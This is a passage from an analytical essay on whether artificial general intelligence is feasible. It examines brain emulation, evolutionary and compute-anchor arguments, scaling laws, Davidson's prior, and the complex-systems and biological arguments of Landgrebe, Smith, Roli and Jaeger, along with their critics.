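Simulating larger brains is a long way off. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, containing roughly 200,000 cells and 500 million connections. A whole mouse brain is about 500 times as large, and a human brain is more than a million times as large. A wiring diagram also leaves out much of what a simulation needs, such as how strong each connection is and how it changes with experience.

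### Chalmers's argument from emulation

David Chalmers made brain emulation the basis of a general argument. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and reasons as follows:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If people emulate this machine, there will be AI.
4. So there will be AI before long, unless something stops people from using their capacity.

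"Before long" means within centuries. Things that might stop people include a disaster such as nuclear war, a lack of interest, and a deliberate decision to prevent it.

Chalmers tries to derive the feasibility that the roadmap assumes. He defines a machine as a system of parts that interact according to laws, and every organ other than the brain appears to be one. He supports the second premise by arguing that computers can simulate the physics of small particles to any desired accuracy, and that biologists keep getting better at understanding and simulating living systems. He defends the third premise by measuring intelligence through behaviour, which sets aside Searle's doubts about understanding.

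Neither reason shows that an emulation would be feasible in practice. The claim about physics is the conjecture behind the simulation argument, and it shows at most that emulation is possible in principle. A simulation that had to follow every molecule would need 10²⁵ times the power of a 10¹⁸ FLOP/s machine. Computers that became 1.5 times as powerful every year would take about 140 years to improve that much. That is still "within centuries", but physical limits on energy would almost certainly end the trend first. So the second premise also needs scale separation, which the record of progress in biology makes plausible but doesn't prove.

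Some people, like Penrose, think that brains do something uncomputable. Chalmers replies, much as Deutsch did, that engineers might build a device that used the same physics. Someone who thinks the mind is not mechanical at all would still reject the first premise.

In 2010 he wrote that he would be surprised if human-level AI arrived within three decades, though he put the chance of it arriving before 2100 at more than half. He thought the difficulty was finding the right algorithms, not building faster hardware.

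### Evolution as a proof that it can be done

Chalmers also sketched an argument from evolution, which Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, quote and examine:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence, mechanically and without a miracle.
2. If evolution can do that, people can probably produce human-level AI before long.
3. So people can probably produce human-level AI before long.

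The roboticist Hans Moravec had compared artificial intelligence to flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane.

The difficult step is inferring what engineers can do from what evolution did. One defence of this inference is that a blind process found the solution, so the problem cannot be extremely hard. Shulman and Bostrom reply that this defence needs separate evidence that engineers are good at the kind of problem evolution solved. The history of evolution cannot provide that evidence.

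Another defence is that people could simply rerun evolution on a computer, and here they worked out the cost. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time. Allowing 100,000 neurons each, and ten times as many again for all other animals, gives 10²⁵ neurons. A very simple simulated neuron needs about 1,000 FLOP/s. To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, the computer would have to run a billion times faster than nature:

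10²⁵ × 10³ × 10⁹ = 10³⁷ FLOP/s

For neuron models of varying detail, Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴, although the bottom should be nearer 10³⁴ based on their own inputs. The fastest supercomputer of the time reached 10¹⁶. Ordinary computers were becoming ten times as powerful every 6.7 years. A century at that rate would multiply the supercomputer's figure by 10¹⁵, to 10³¹, only just reaching the bottom of the stated range.

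Engineers could certainly search more efficiently than evolution did. Much of natural selection acted on traits such as resistance to parasites, the same lethal mutations kept recurring, and selection often favoured animals that matured fast over animals that learned well. Shulman and Bostrom could find no way to estimate how much computation a more efficient search would save. They wrote that it might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, but doubted that it would be enough.

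### Observers on lucky planets

Both defences also assume that the evolution of intelligence was not a fluke. Even if intelligence evolved on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, everyone who wonders how hard it was to evolve would live on a planet where it did. Human existence therefore seems to be no evidence that intelligence is easy to produce. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect.

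How much it matters depends on an unsettled question about how people should reason from their own existence. In one of their examples, God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if tails, each in a numbered room. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms.

- Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of all the people who exist. Everyone is in the first ten rooms after heads, but only 1% are after tails, so the probability of heads is 100/101.
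- The self-indication assumption adds that your existence favours hypotheses with more people in them. Tails has a hundred times as many, which exactly cancels the effect of the room number, so the probability of heads is 1/2.

The self-indication assumption strongly supports the argument from evolution because it favors hypotheses under which more observers like us exist, and there are vastly more such observers if intelligence evolves easily. Someone who was undecided between easy evolution and a one-in-10¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of intelligence evolving should now consider easy evolution about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that many people will distrust so strong a conclusion from so little evidence.

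Under self-sampling, the evidence must come from facts that people were not certain to observe. Intelligent observers must find that intelligence evolved once among their ancestors, but they will not necessarily find clever animals elsewhere. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses nevertheless developed memory and tool use, as did crows and elephants on other branches. Getting from a primitive nervous system to that kind of ability evidently did not require extraordinary luck.

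This evidence doesn't show that the first or last steps toward human-level intelligence were likely. All these animals inherited neurons from a shared ancestor, so the evolution of neurons could have been a fluke. Only one lineage went on to reach human-level intelligence, though humans may have prevented others from doing so by occupying the niche for tool-using animals.

The physicist Brandon Carter pointed out that human intelligence appeared late in the period during which Earth can support life. If intelligence normally evolved much faster, observers would usually find themselves on younger planets. So intelligence probably takes far longer to evolve, on average, than planets can support life, and people are here because Earth was lucky.

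The same reasoning limits how lucky Earth can have been. A "hard step" is one that would take longer, on average, than the planet stays habitable. The chance of completing n hard steps in order within a time t is roughly proportional to tⁿ. Of the planets that complete them within the habitable period T, a fraction (t/T)ⁿ will therefore have finished by time t. Humans appeared about four-fifths of the way through Earth's habitable period:

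- With seven hard steps, 0.8⁷ = 21% of successful planets would have finished so early.
- With a hundred, the figure is 0.8¹⁰⁰, or about two in ten billion.

The record is consistent with a handful of improbable "hard steps", but not with hundreds. In this model the earlier hard steps fall at random over the whole history of life. If there were seven, and the last occurred in the 6 million years since humans and chimpanzees separated, the chance that any of the other six also did is about 6 × 6 million / 4.5 billion, or 0.8%. The differences between human and ape minds therefore probably required at most one hard step.

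Shulman and Bostrom conclude that selection effects make the argument from evolution weaker than its supporters supposed, but not severely so. The effects weaken the argument from emulation even less, because brains now exist, however lucky their evolution was. Engineers can study brains and train machines on what people have written, so they don't need to repeat any luck that evolution had.

### Matching a brain without copying it

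A machine could also do a brain's work without imitating its parts, as a calculator adds without simulating neurons. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) estimates how much computing power would be enough, given suitable software. He assumes that powerful enough computers could in principle perform any cognitive task a brain can, so his estimate gives no evidence that this is feasible.

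The report, for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, draws on conversations with more than 30 experts and uses four methods. The most direct is to count the signals that synapses receive. A brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each receives a signal between once every ten seconds and once a second, which makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

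Carlsmith also made estimates by scaling up from programs that do the job of a small part of the brain, such as the retina, and from the brain's internal communication. He derived an upper limit from the energy a brain uses. He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and that a machine is unlikely to need more than 10²¹. AI Impacts (2015) had arrived at a somewhat higher figure, about 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷, by estimating how fast brains pass messages internally. This assumes that brains and computers have a similar ratio of calculation to communication, which AI Impacts had not checked.

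Carlsmith's central figure is a thousandth of the roadmap's figure for simulating individual neurons, because he doesn't require the machine to work as a brain does. One Nvidia H100 chip, on sale since 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the low precision that neural networks use. If he is right, single chips fast enough to match a person have been on sale for years, and only the program is missing. His estimate doesn't cover how hard that program is to find.

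### Cotra's anchors

Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague, tried to estimate the cost of finding the program. Her 2020 report forecasts "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. It asks how much computation people would need to train such a system with the methods of 2020. It uses six biological reference points, or anchors, and the lowest and highest are simple to work out:

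- **Lifetime anchor.** A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 10⁹ seconds, about 32 years, performs 10²⁴ operations. This is what a person uses to grow up and learn.
- **Evolution anchor.** All the nervous systems alive at a typical moment in the past perform about 10²⁵ operations a second. Over 10¹⁶ seconds, on the order of a billion years, that makes 10⁴¹.

The anchors differ by a factor of 10¹⁷ because they measure different things. The lifetime anchor leaves out the work evolution did in shaping the brain's structure before a child is born. The evolution anchor includes all of evolution's work, even the parts that had nothing to do with intelligence. It is a safe upper limit only if Earth was not unusually lucky. It is also very approximate, since Shulman and Bostrom's figure for simple neurons comes to about 3 × 10⁴⁴ operations in total.

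Cotra gave the lifetime anchor a weight of 5% and the evolution anchor 10%. Most of the rest went to four anchors in between, three of which estimate the computation needed to train a neural network about as powerful as a brain. She reserved 10% for the possibility that even the highest anchor is too low. Combined with assumptions about spending, hardware and algorithms, these weights gave a median date of around 2050. The model assumes feasibility in principle, and its conclusions about feasibility in practice depend on the weights, which are her own judgments.

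Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the risks of AI, objected in 2021 that a machine would use computation so differently from a brain or from evolution that neither number is much help in estimating how much it would need. This is a serious objection to the predicted dates, but a weaker one against the more modest use of the anchors, which is to show that a known process produced intelligence with a finite amount of computation.

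### The anchors and today's training runs

Training runs have since passed the lifetime anchor. Kaplan disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10²⁶ operations. Vladimir Nesov noted in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that the largest models could have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" of them.

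A training run of 10²⁶ operations uses 100 times as much computation as the lifetime anchor and 10⁻¹⁵ times as much as the evolution anchor. If today's models fall short of AGI, then a human lifetime's worth of computation was not enough with the training methods used so far. The evolution anchor was far too high if AGI already exists, as Chen and his colleagues say it does.

Cotra's forecast erred most clearly on algorithms. She expected the computation needed for a given result to halve every two or three years, which would make training four to eight times as efficient between 2020 and 2026. The estimates collected by Genewein and colleagues have efficiency growing 3 to 6 times per year. The lower rate gives 3⁶, or about a 700-fold gain, over six years. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ operations in 2026 achieves what would have taken about 7 × 10²⁸ with 2020 methods. In 2022, Cotra moved her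 median date earlier, to about 2040.

Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year hardware provides 1.5 times as much computation per dollar, spending grows 2.5-fold and algorithms become three times as efficient. Together these trends multiply "effective" computation by about ten a year, so reaching the evolution anchor would take fifteen more years. But spending would then have to grow by 2.5¹⁵, nearly a million-fold, which no economy could support. If spending stayed level and the other two trends continued, it would take 23 years, and nobody knows whether algorithms can keep improving for that long. Hardware supply also sets a limit. The computing power used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year over the past decade, but Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing only 2.5-fold a year.

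### What scaling laws predict

All these comparisons need some link between computation and ability. Scaling laws provide the best-measured one. In 2020 Jared Kaplan, who wrote Anthropic's 2026 disclosure, and several colleagues found that a language model's loss, its average penalty per token in pretraining, falls smoothly as the model's size, data and computation grow. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a widely used version in 2022:

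L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of adjustable values in the model, D is the number of tokens in its training data, and the penalty per token is −ln p. Their own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion adjustable values and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens:

L = 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16 = 1.94

Making both the model and its training data ten times as large takes about a hundred times the computation and lowers the predicted loss to 1.81. The probability the model typically gives to the correct token rises from about 14% to 16%. Even with an unlimited model and unlimited data, the formula predicts a loss of 1.69, which corresponds to a probability of about 18%, because nobody can predict exactly what a writer will put next.

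Researchers found these laws by measurement, and no theory derives them from first principles. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues later found that somewhat different constants fit the same data better. Genewein and colleagues say that scaling laws have predicted improvements very well over a limited range but sometimes break down. A law fitted to past models may not hold for future ones.

Nor is loss the same thing as general ability. Nothing in the formula marks the point at which a model can do a person's job. Kaplan regards loss as an excellent research tool that helps to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models practise tasks such as writing code and solving scientific problems. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of his article, lists his examples, with scores on an index of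 overall capability:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss but are far apart on the index. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but ranks only third in capability. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Each company measures loss with its own code, so the figures are not comparable between companies. Lower loss usually improves capability, but predicting loss is not enough to predict AGI. Scaling laws do not imply that AGI is feasible, nor do they depend on its being feasible.

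### Davidson's estimate from past failures

In a 2021 report, Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, asked what probability someone should give to AGI if all they knew was that researchers had been trying to build it since 1956 without success.

His model treats each year as a trial. Before the first trial, the chance of success is 1/300, a figure he chose by comparing AGI with other ambitious research goals. Each failure makes success slightly less likely the next year, so after n failures the chance is 1/(300 + n). By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures. The chance that the next 16 years would all fail too is

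363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379

because all the numbers in between cancel. The chance of at least one success by 2036 is therefore 16/379, or about 4%.

The answer depends heavily on the assumed chance of success in the first year. A chance of 1/100 gives 9%, and 1/1,000 gives 1.5%. Davidson also defined trials in other ways, such as a fixed increase in the number of researchers or in the computation available. These raise the estimated probability because both have grown quickly. His overall estimate was about 8% by 2036.

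The simple calculation assumes that AGI is possible, because the chance of eventual success approaches 100% if the trials continue forever. Davidson's fuller model reserves part of the initial probability, say 20%, for the possibility that AGI is impossible.

1. If AGI is possible, the chance of 64 failures in a row is 299/363, or about 82%. If it is impossible, the chance is 100%.
2. After 64 failures, the probability that it is impossible has risen to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.82), or about 23%.
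3. The chance of success by 2036 falls from 4.2% to 77% of that, or about 3.2%.

Decades of failure are only weak evidence that AGI is impossible, because a solvable but very hard problem would probably also have gone unsolved for this long. The 20% has to be based on something else, such as the arguments for and against feasibility.

The model is also a poor guide now because, by design, it ignores evidence of progress. If AGI has not yet arrived, another six years of failure lower its chance for the coming year from 1/364 to 1/370, whether machines made no progress in those years or learned to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

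## Arguments that living and complex systems cannot be modelled (from 2022)

Sandberg and Bostrom accepted that nobody could emulate a brain if it had no level at which finer detail stops mattering. In their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022; second edition 2025), Landgrebe and Smith made the stronger claim that nobody can ever obtain an adequate mathematical model of the system that produces human intelligence, and that AGI is therefore impossible. They defended this view again in their October 2026 paper, which also contains their objection to Deutsch's principle. Also in 2022, three other researchers argued from biology that organisms can do something no algorithm can.

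### The argument from complex systems

Landgrebe, who trained in medicine and biochemistry, runs an AI software company, and Smith is a philosopher. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings.
2. People can model complex systems only partially, approximately and for limited purposes.
3. Computers run algorithms, and algorithms carry out mathematical models.
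4. A machine with human-level intelligence would have to run an adequate model of the system that produces it.
5. So nobody will ever build such a machine.

They contrast complex systems with "logic systems", whose behaviour explicit equations can capture. A machine with a million parts may be very complicated and still be a logic system. In a review of the book, the philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023) lists the seven properties by which it identifies complex systems:

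- Their parts and boundaries change over time.
- Their parts interact in ways that depend on what kind of part each one is.
- Several of the basic physical forces act in them at once.
- They are non-ergodic.
- A steady supply of energy keeps them from settling into equilibrium.
- The line between the system and its surroundings keeps shifting.
- They are chaotic, so tiny differences at the start can become large ones later.

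The weather and the stock market are familiar examples of complex systems. *Why machines do not understand* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2023), a reply to another philosopher, compares a computer's imitation of the mind to a weather forecast, which only partly imitates the weather.

They argue that a faster computer would not help, because people lack the model it would need to run. They accept that simulation may be possible in principle, so "mathematically impossible" is a weaker claim here than it is for the halting problem. A suitable program may exist, but they deny that anyone could ever find it.

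### What ergodic means

The October 2026 paper relies mainly on the fourth property, which concerns ergodicity. Mathematicians define ergodicity for a system with a set of possible states, a rule T that takes each state to the next, and a probability for each set of states. T must leave these probabilities unchanged. The system is ergodic if its states cannot be divided into regions that it never moves between. More exactly, any set of states that T neither leads into nor out of must have a probability of 0 or 1.

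In 1931 the mathematician George Birkhoff proved what follows from this. For an ergodic system and any quantity f with a finite average,

[f(x) + f(Tx) + … + f(Tⁿ⁻¹x)] / n → E[f]

as n grows, for almost every starting state x. The left side is the average along one history, and E[f] is the average over all possible states. In an idealised bottle of water at rest, for example, a single molecule eventually spends equal time in equal parts of the bottle. Following it for long enough gives the same average as looking at all the molecules at once. According to Landgrebe and Smith, this stops being true if someone heats or shakes the bottle.

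They illustrate non-ergodicity with a gamble that the physicist Ole Peters described. In each round, a fair coin flip multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6.

- Expected factor per round: ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05
- Typical factor per round: √(1.5 × 0.6) = √0.9 ≈ 0.949

After two rounds, the four equally likely results are 2.25, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.36 times the original stake. Their average is 1.1025, a gain of 5% a round, but three of the four results are losses. After 100 rounds, the expected value of a $100 stake is about $13,150, but a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has 52 cents left, and only about 14% of players are ahead. A few very large winnings pull up the average, while almost everyone who plays for long enough loses nearly all their money.

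### From non-ergodic processes to machine learning

In supervised learning, engineers train a model to have a low average error on known examples and use that average to estimate its error on new ones. Like Valiant's theorem, this relies on the old and new examples coming from the same source. If the source changes, which is called distribution shift, a low training error does not guarantee a low error on new examples. Landgrebe and Smith hold that human intelligence and its surroundings are non-ergodic, so nobody can sample them adequately, and that what a machine encounters in use will always differ from its training data.

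This confuses a change in the range of outcomes with a change in the rule that produces them. In Peters's gamble, the range of players' fortunes changes from round to round, but the odds stay the same. A learner that watched a few hundred rounds could work out the two factors and their probabilities, and use them to predict both the growing average and the typical player's ruin.

An even simpler process shows that non-ergodic data can be easy to learn from. Someone picks one of two coins at random and tosses it forever. One coin lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. The process is non-ergodic because the average over both possibilities is 50% heads, while the share of heads in any single history settles at either 90% or 10%. If eight of the first ten tosses are heads, the odds are already 9⁶ = 531,441 to 1 that the coin is the one that favours heads.

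Distribution shift can also occur in an ergodic process. If a climate repeats exactly the same seasons every year, the average along any one history matches the average over all days of the year, but a model trained only on July will do badly in January.

Landgrebe and Smith warn that the gamble "does not generalise to real complex systems", which lack its regularity. That may be so, but then their argument depends on the absence of regularity, which non-ergodicity does not imply. The world people live in changes constantly but still has a great deal of lasting structure, including the laws of physics, the grammar of languages and the habits of other people.

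Some learning methods don't assume a fixed source at all. Suppose 1,000 forecasters predict each day whether it will rain, and one of them is always right. A learner follows the majority of those who have made no mistakes so far. Whenever this majority is wrong, at least half of the remaining forecasters drop out, so the learner can be wrong at most nine times, whatever the weather does. If no forecaster is perfect, the learner can give more weight to those with better records and choose among them at random. Its expected number of mistakes over T days then exceeds that of the best of N forecasters by at most

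√(T ln N / 2)

For 1,000 forecasters and 10,000 days, this is 186 mistakes, or less than 2% of the days. AIXI's theory does not assume ergodic environments either.

These guarantees are relative, so if all the forecasters are bad, the learner will be bad too. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that no list of candidate models contains a good one for human life, but that would be a further claim about the world, which the mathematics of ergodicity can't establish. The lack of a guarantee also doesn't prove that a system will fail. Many doctors who trained in one country do well in another, though nobody can guarantee that they will.

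### Rapaport's reply

Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, rejects the book's premise that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human "neurocognitive system" in software. Emulating a system means following the same steps, while simulating it can mean producing the same results by any method, and Rapaport argues that AGI needs only the results. He adds that there is no generic brain to copy, and that a machine's abilities need only fall somewhere within the human range.

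A model can also be useful because it leaves things out. Rapaport borrows the physicist Frank Wilczek's example of a balloonist, who needs to know the temperature and pressure of the gas in the balloon and would gain nothing from a description of every atom.

Landgrebe and Smith argue in their 2026 paper that intelligent behaviour needs the whole system, because drugs or illnesses impair such behaviour even when they disturb only part of the brain's functioning. This shows that a brain depends on its parts, but not that every intelligent machine needs counterparts of them. Birds need feathers to fly, for example, but aeroplanes don't.

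Rapaport also distinguishes two meanings of "cannot". It could mean that no known mathematics can model complex systems, or that no such mathematics could exist. He argues that the book asserts the second but supports only the first. The proof that the halting problem is unsolvable derives a contradiction from assuming that a solution exists, and the book contains nothing comparable. Its authors expect mathematicians to discover new kinds of model. However, they say that modelling complex systems would take a bigger advance than the invention of calculus, and cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having ruled it out. Rapaport answers that people before calculus could not have imagined calculus either.

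Simon also objects to the book's definition of complex systems as those that people cannot model well enough for reliable use in technology. This definition makes the claim that nobody can model a complex system nearly true by definition. The argument therefore needs proof that brains, or the parts of their activity that matter for intelligence, are complex in this sense. Simon notes that researchers disagree, for example, about how chaotic a healthy brain is.

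Rapaport is less fair when he takes Landgrebe and Smith to demand a perfect model. As Simon explains their terms, a model has to predict accurately enough for the task at hand. So they can grant that AGI doesn't need a perfect model and still deny that anyone can build one that is accurate enough. Rapaport shows that they haven't proved this, but he doesn't prove that such a model is possible.

The book describes mastery of language as both necessary and sufficient for AGI, and claims that people could not even begin to collect the data needed to train a neural network to respond appropriately to any given conversation as a whole. GPT-4.5, trained on text that people had collected, later passed for human in most of its five-minute conversations. Five minutes of chat is much less than "any given conversation", but the data turned out to be less of an obstacle than the book expected. Landgrebe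 and Smith now class language models as partial models of a complex system. If partial models can be this good, the argument needs a limit on how far they can improve, and it includes none.

### Brains as a possible counterexample

Landgrebe and Smith grant that human brains respond suitably to non-ergodic processes. But a brain's experience is finite, and its later experience differs from its earlier experience. If distribution shift alone prevented general competence, people would not be generally competent either.

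Simon develops this into a dilemma by asking whether people really cope with hurricanes and stock market crashes. To the extent that they do, they rely on rough and often faulty approximations, and computer models are among their best tools for dealing with hurricanes. If such approximations are enough for coping, a machine can use them too. If they aren't, people don't cope, and a machine wouldn't have to cope to match them.

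Brains therefore show that a finite physical system can act intelligently in an open, changing world, but they do not by themselves show that a computer can. Landgrebe and Smith can reply that brains act intelligently because they are complex systems themselves. Their argument then depends again on the premise that a machine must reproduce whatever makes brains work.

Simon has two replies to that. The first is that a machine could be intelligent without matching any actual person. Similarly, meteorologists can build models that behave as hurricanes generally do, even though they can't predict to the minute when a particular hurricane will reach land. Simon admits that someone still has to show that intelligence can be modelled this way.

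He also doubts that complexity is out of reach for engineers. In Conway's Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on and off by a few fixed rules, and the resulting patterns can arguably have all seven properties. Neural network training has several of them. The network's internal numbers keep changing, small differences can send training in different directions, and training can get stuck in one region of possible settings, which makes it non-ergodic. People made both systems without first having a model that predicted everything the systems would do.

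### Benchmarks and unseen material

Landgrebe and Smith also dispute the evidence that machines are becoming generally capable. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems from public software projects, on which the best systems scored nearly 80%. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, after its staff examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. They also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

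Memorised solutions inflate a model's score, while some of the flawed tests lowered scores by rejecting correct programs. When SWE-bench Pro appeared in 2025, leading models scored only about 23% on it. It includes private code that models were unlikely to have seen, but Landgrebe and Smith note that its tasks are also longer and harder, so memorisation explains only part of the gap.

They add that some commercial models could guess answer options that researchers had hidden from multiple-choice tests, and that a review of 55 studies found no consistently reliable way to detect such leaks. Models that grade other models tend to favour longer answers. They see all this as an effect of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it.

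These are sound reasons to distrust particular scores, but Landgrebe and Smith say that faulty benchmarks do not prove their thesis. They also grant that models still have some success on tests designed to prevent memorisation, and that language models are very effective in software engineering if people check the output carefully.

They also make a bolder prediction, that tests built from new, unpublished material will show that machines cannot cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material". Taken literally, this was already false of GPT-2, because most of its sentences had grammatical structures that appeared nowhere in its training data. An AI-built proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, cited by Genewein and colleagues, is stronger evidence, because no training text could have contained the proof before it existed.

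They could reply that mathematics is a logic system with fixed rules, while their argument concerns open environments. That is a fair limit on what the proof shows, but it applies equally to their own evidence. They say *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) already makes the weakness obvious, but in that study models failed on larger versions of puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, whose rules never change. A better test would be months of work among people who change their minds, with problems that nobody could have prepared for.

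### Why organisms might do what algorithms cannot

In *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) base the biological argument on how living things find affordances, which are the opportunities and obstacles that surroundings present to a creature with goals. For example, a step is an opportunity to climb, and a locked door is an obstacle to entry.

One of their examples is an engine block. It is made to drive a car, but it can also be the chassis of a tractor or a paperweight, its cylinders can hold wine bottles, and its corners can crack coconuts. Nobody can list all its possible uses in advance, and one use does not follow logically from another. The argument then continues:

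1. An algorithm works with a fixed stock of categories and rules, which the authors call its ontology.
2. It can derive only what that stock already implies.
3. New uses of things are not on any list and don't follow from the known uses.
4. So an algorithm cannot discover truly new uses, whereas organisms do so constantly.
5. General intelligence requires this ability, so AGI is impossible for any system equivalent to a Turing machine.

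They apply the same reasoning to robots. Suppose a robot's goal is to open a coconut and it has only the engine block. Moving at random, it might bump into the block and register that it is hard and sharp. But it would not know that this matters more than the block's ability to slide to the left. The robot may have to combine several such discoveries to crack the nut, and it would have no sign along the way that it was getting closer.

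The weak step is from "nobody can list the uses" to "no algorithm can find them". A robot doesn't need a list of uses, because it acts by moving. An arm with seven joints, each of which can turn either way or stay still, has 3⁷ = 2,187 possible moves at each moment, and a programmer can easily specify them all. Every way of cracking a coconut that the arm can carry out is some sequence of these moves. There are about 10³³⁴ sequences of 100 moves, which is too many to try blindly. The task is therefore a search problem, and whether a machine can solve it depends on how well its learning guides the search.

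Roli and colleagues say that a program could work out the coconut trick if it knew that the block has hard, sharp corners, that hitting breakable things against such corners breaks them, and that coconuts are breakable. They argue that a machine with this knowledge has not really discovered anything new. But a person would probably use the same ordinary knowledge, and if every use that a machine finds counts as one it already implicitly had, no performance could refute the claim.

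As further evidence, Roli and colleagues mention computer simulations of evolution such as Avida. Avida's digital organisms can evolve into parasites that feed on others, but such simulations tend to stop producing greater complexity after a while. Roli and colleagues attribute this to the simulations' fixed ontology. Limited resources could also explain the plateau, since natural evolution has had vastly more organisms and time than any simulation.

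### Picking out what is relevant

Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, extend the argument to all cognition. They say that algorithms live in a "small world", where someone has already defined every problem. Organisms live in a "large world" of scarce and ambiguous cues, and must work out what matters before they can solve anything. The paper calls this relevance realisation and gives three main reasons why no algorithm can fully capture it:

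- The features that might be relevant to a situation do not form a set that anyone can specify beforehand.
- Relevant features have no property in common that a program could test for.
- Narrowing down the features to search is itself a search problem, which needs its own narrowing down, and so on without end.

On their account, organisms escape this regress because they have goals of their own, whereas an algorithm has only the purposes that people give it. A living cell continually makes its own parts. Its enzymes, for example, take part in the reactions that produce more enzymes. If this process stops, the cell dies, so some things are good for it and others bad. A bacterium that swims towards food and away from poison is already picking out what is relevant to it.

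This argument explains well why anything matters to an organism, but it is less convincing as a limit on what algorithms can do. The regress ends for a bacterium because evolution has equipped it to respond to certain chemicals. Training could similarly give a machine a starting point, as an inductive bias, even if nothing mattered to the machine. Language models already make many of the everyday judgments of relevance that Fodor thought might be beyond computers.

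The argument also does not support Jaeger and colleagues' statement that algorithms which think and act like people are a "pipe dream". They compare their conclusion to Gödel's incompleteness theorem and say that a formal description will always leave out some part of relevance realisation, but they allow that an algorithm can "mimic" the process. An incomplete imitation may still be as good as a typical person, who also misses things.

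### Capability, agency or life

Published replies to the biological argument are scarce. In *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World*, an informal discussion on the forum LessWrong, one contributor disputes the claim that an AI system's actions never arise from the "historicity of internal organization". They take this phrase to mean memory, which language models have both in their trained weights and in the text they are working on. This is a reasonable reply to the wording, but it does not address the point about self-maintenance, since a model's memory does not keep the model in existence.

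Some roboticists take the opposite view of affordances without addressing the paper. *Developing Intelligent Robots that Grasp Affordance* assumes that the insight needed to see a new use for an object must be computable from memories of objects and actions, and proposes a design for a robot that could learn to do this. The design is only a proposal, but it shows that the premise that such insights can't be computed is disputed.

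Roli and colleagues raise the most important objection themselves, which is that perhaps no experiment could distinguish a real agent from a sophisticated algorithm that mimics one. In that case, they acknowledge, their argument "may be of no practical importance". They answer that their theory explains more about organisms, including how living things maintain and repair themselves. This supports it as a theory of life but gives no reason to expect a machine to fail at a particular task. They also allow that computers may achieve "quite impressive and general abilities", which is close to what most definitions of AGI require. They limit their conclusion to systems equivalent to Turing machines, and suggest that engineers might get around it by building robots from living cells.

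Later work puts more emphasis on agency. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, argues that artificial "agents" are not proper agents and will not become so. He still held this view in July 2026, when the notes to Brain Inspired's *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026) described judging which problems are worth solving as a fundamental difference between organisms and AI.

In *Genealogies of organizational closure*, Rubin, Roli and colleagues (2026) make a narrower claim, mainly about life. They call the way organisms produce themselves non-computable, meaning that no algorithmic description fully captures how a living thing creates the conditions for its own existence. They explain that this does not rule out simulating the process on a computer. Someone can accept their claim and still expect AGI, because a machine can write a proof or plan a journey without producing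 its own parts.

Agency would matter for AGI if people's ordinary tasks required it. Someone who runs a shop has to notice which problems need attention, and a machine that waited for others to define each problem could not do the job. Experiments can test whether machines can learn to notice such things. The machine's goal of keeping the shop profitable would come from its owner, whereas a shopkeeper's need to eat comes from evolution, but this difference doesn't imply that the machine would run the shop worse.

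## The claimed proof that learning human-level cognition is intractable (from 2023)

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to prove that "creating systems with human(-like or -level) cognition is intrinsically computationally intractable". The paper first circulated as a preprint in 2023, from a group led by Iris van Rooij, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University in the Netherlands. Landgrebe and Smith deny that anyone will ever find the program for a mind, but they have no theorem about the search for it.

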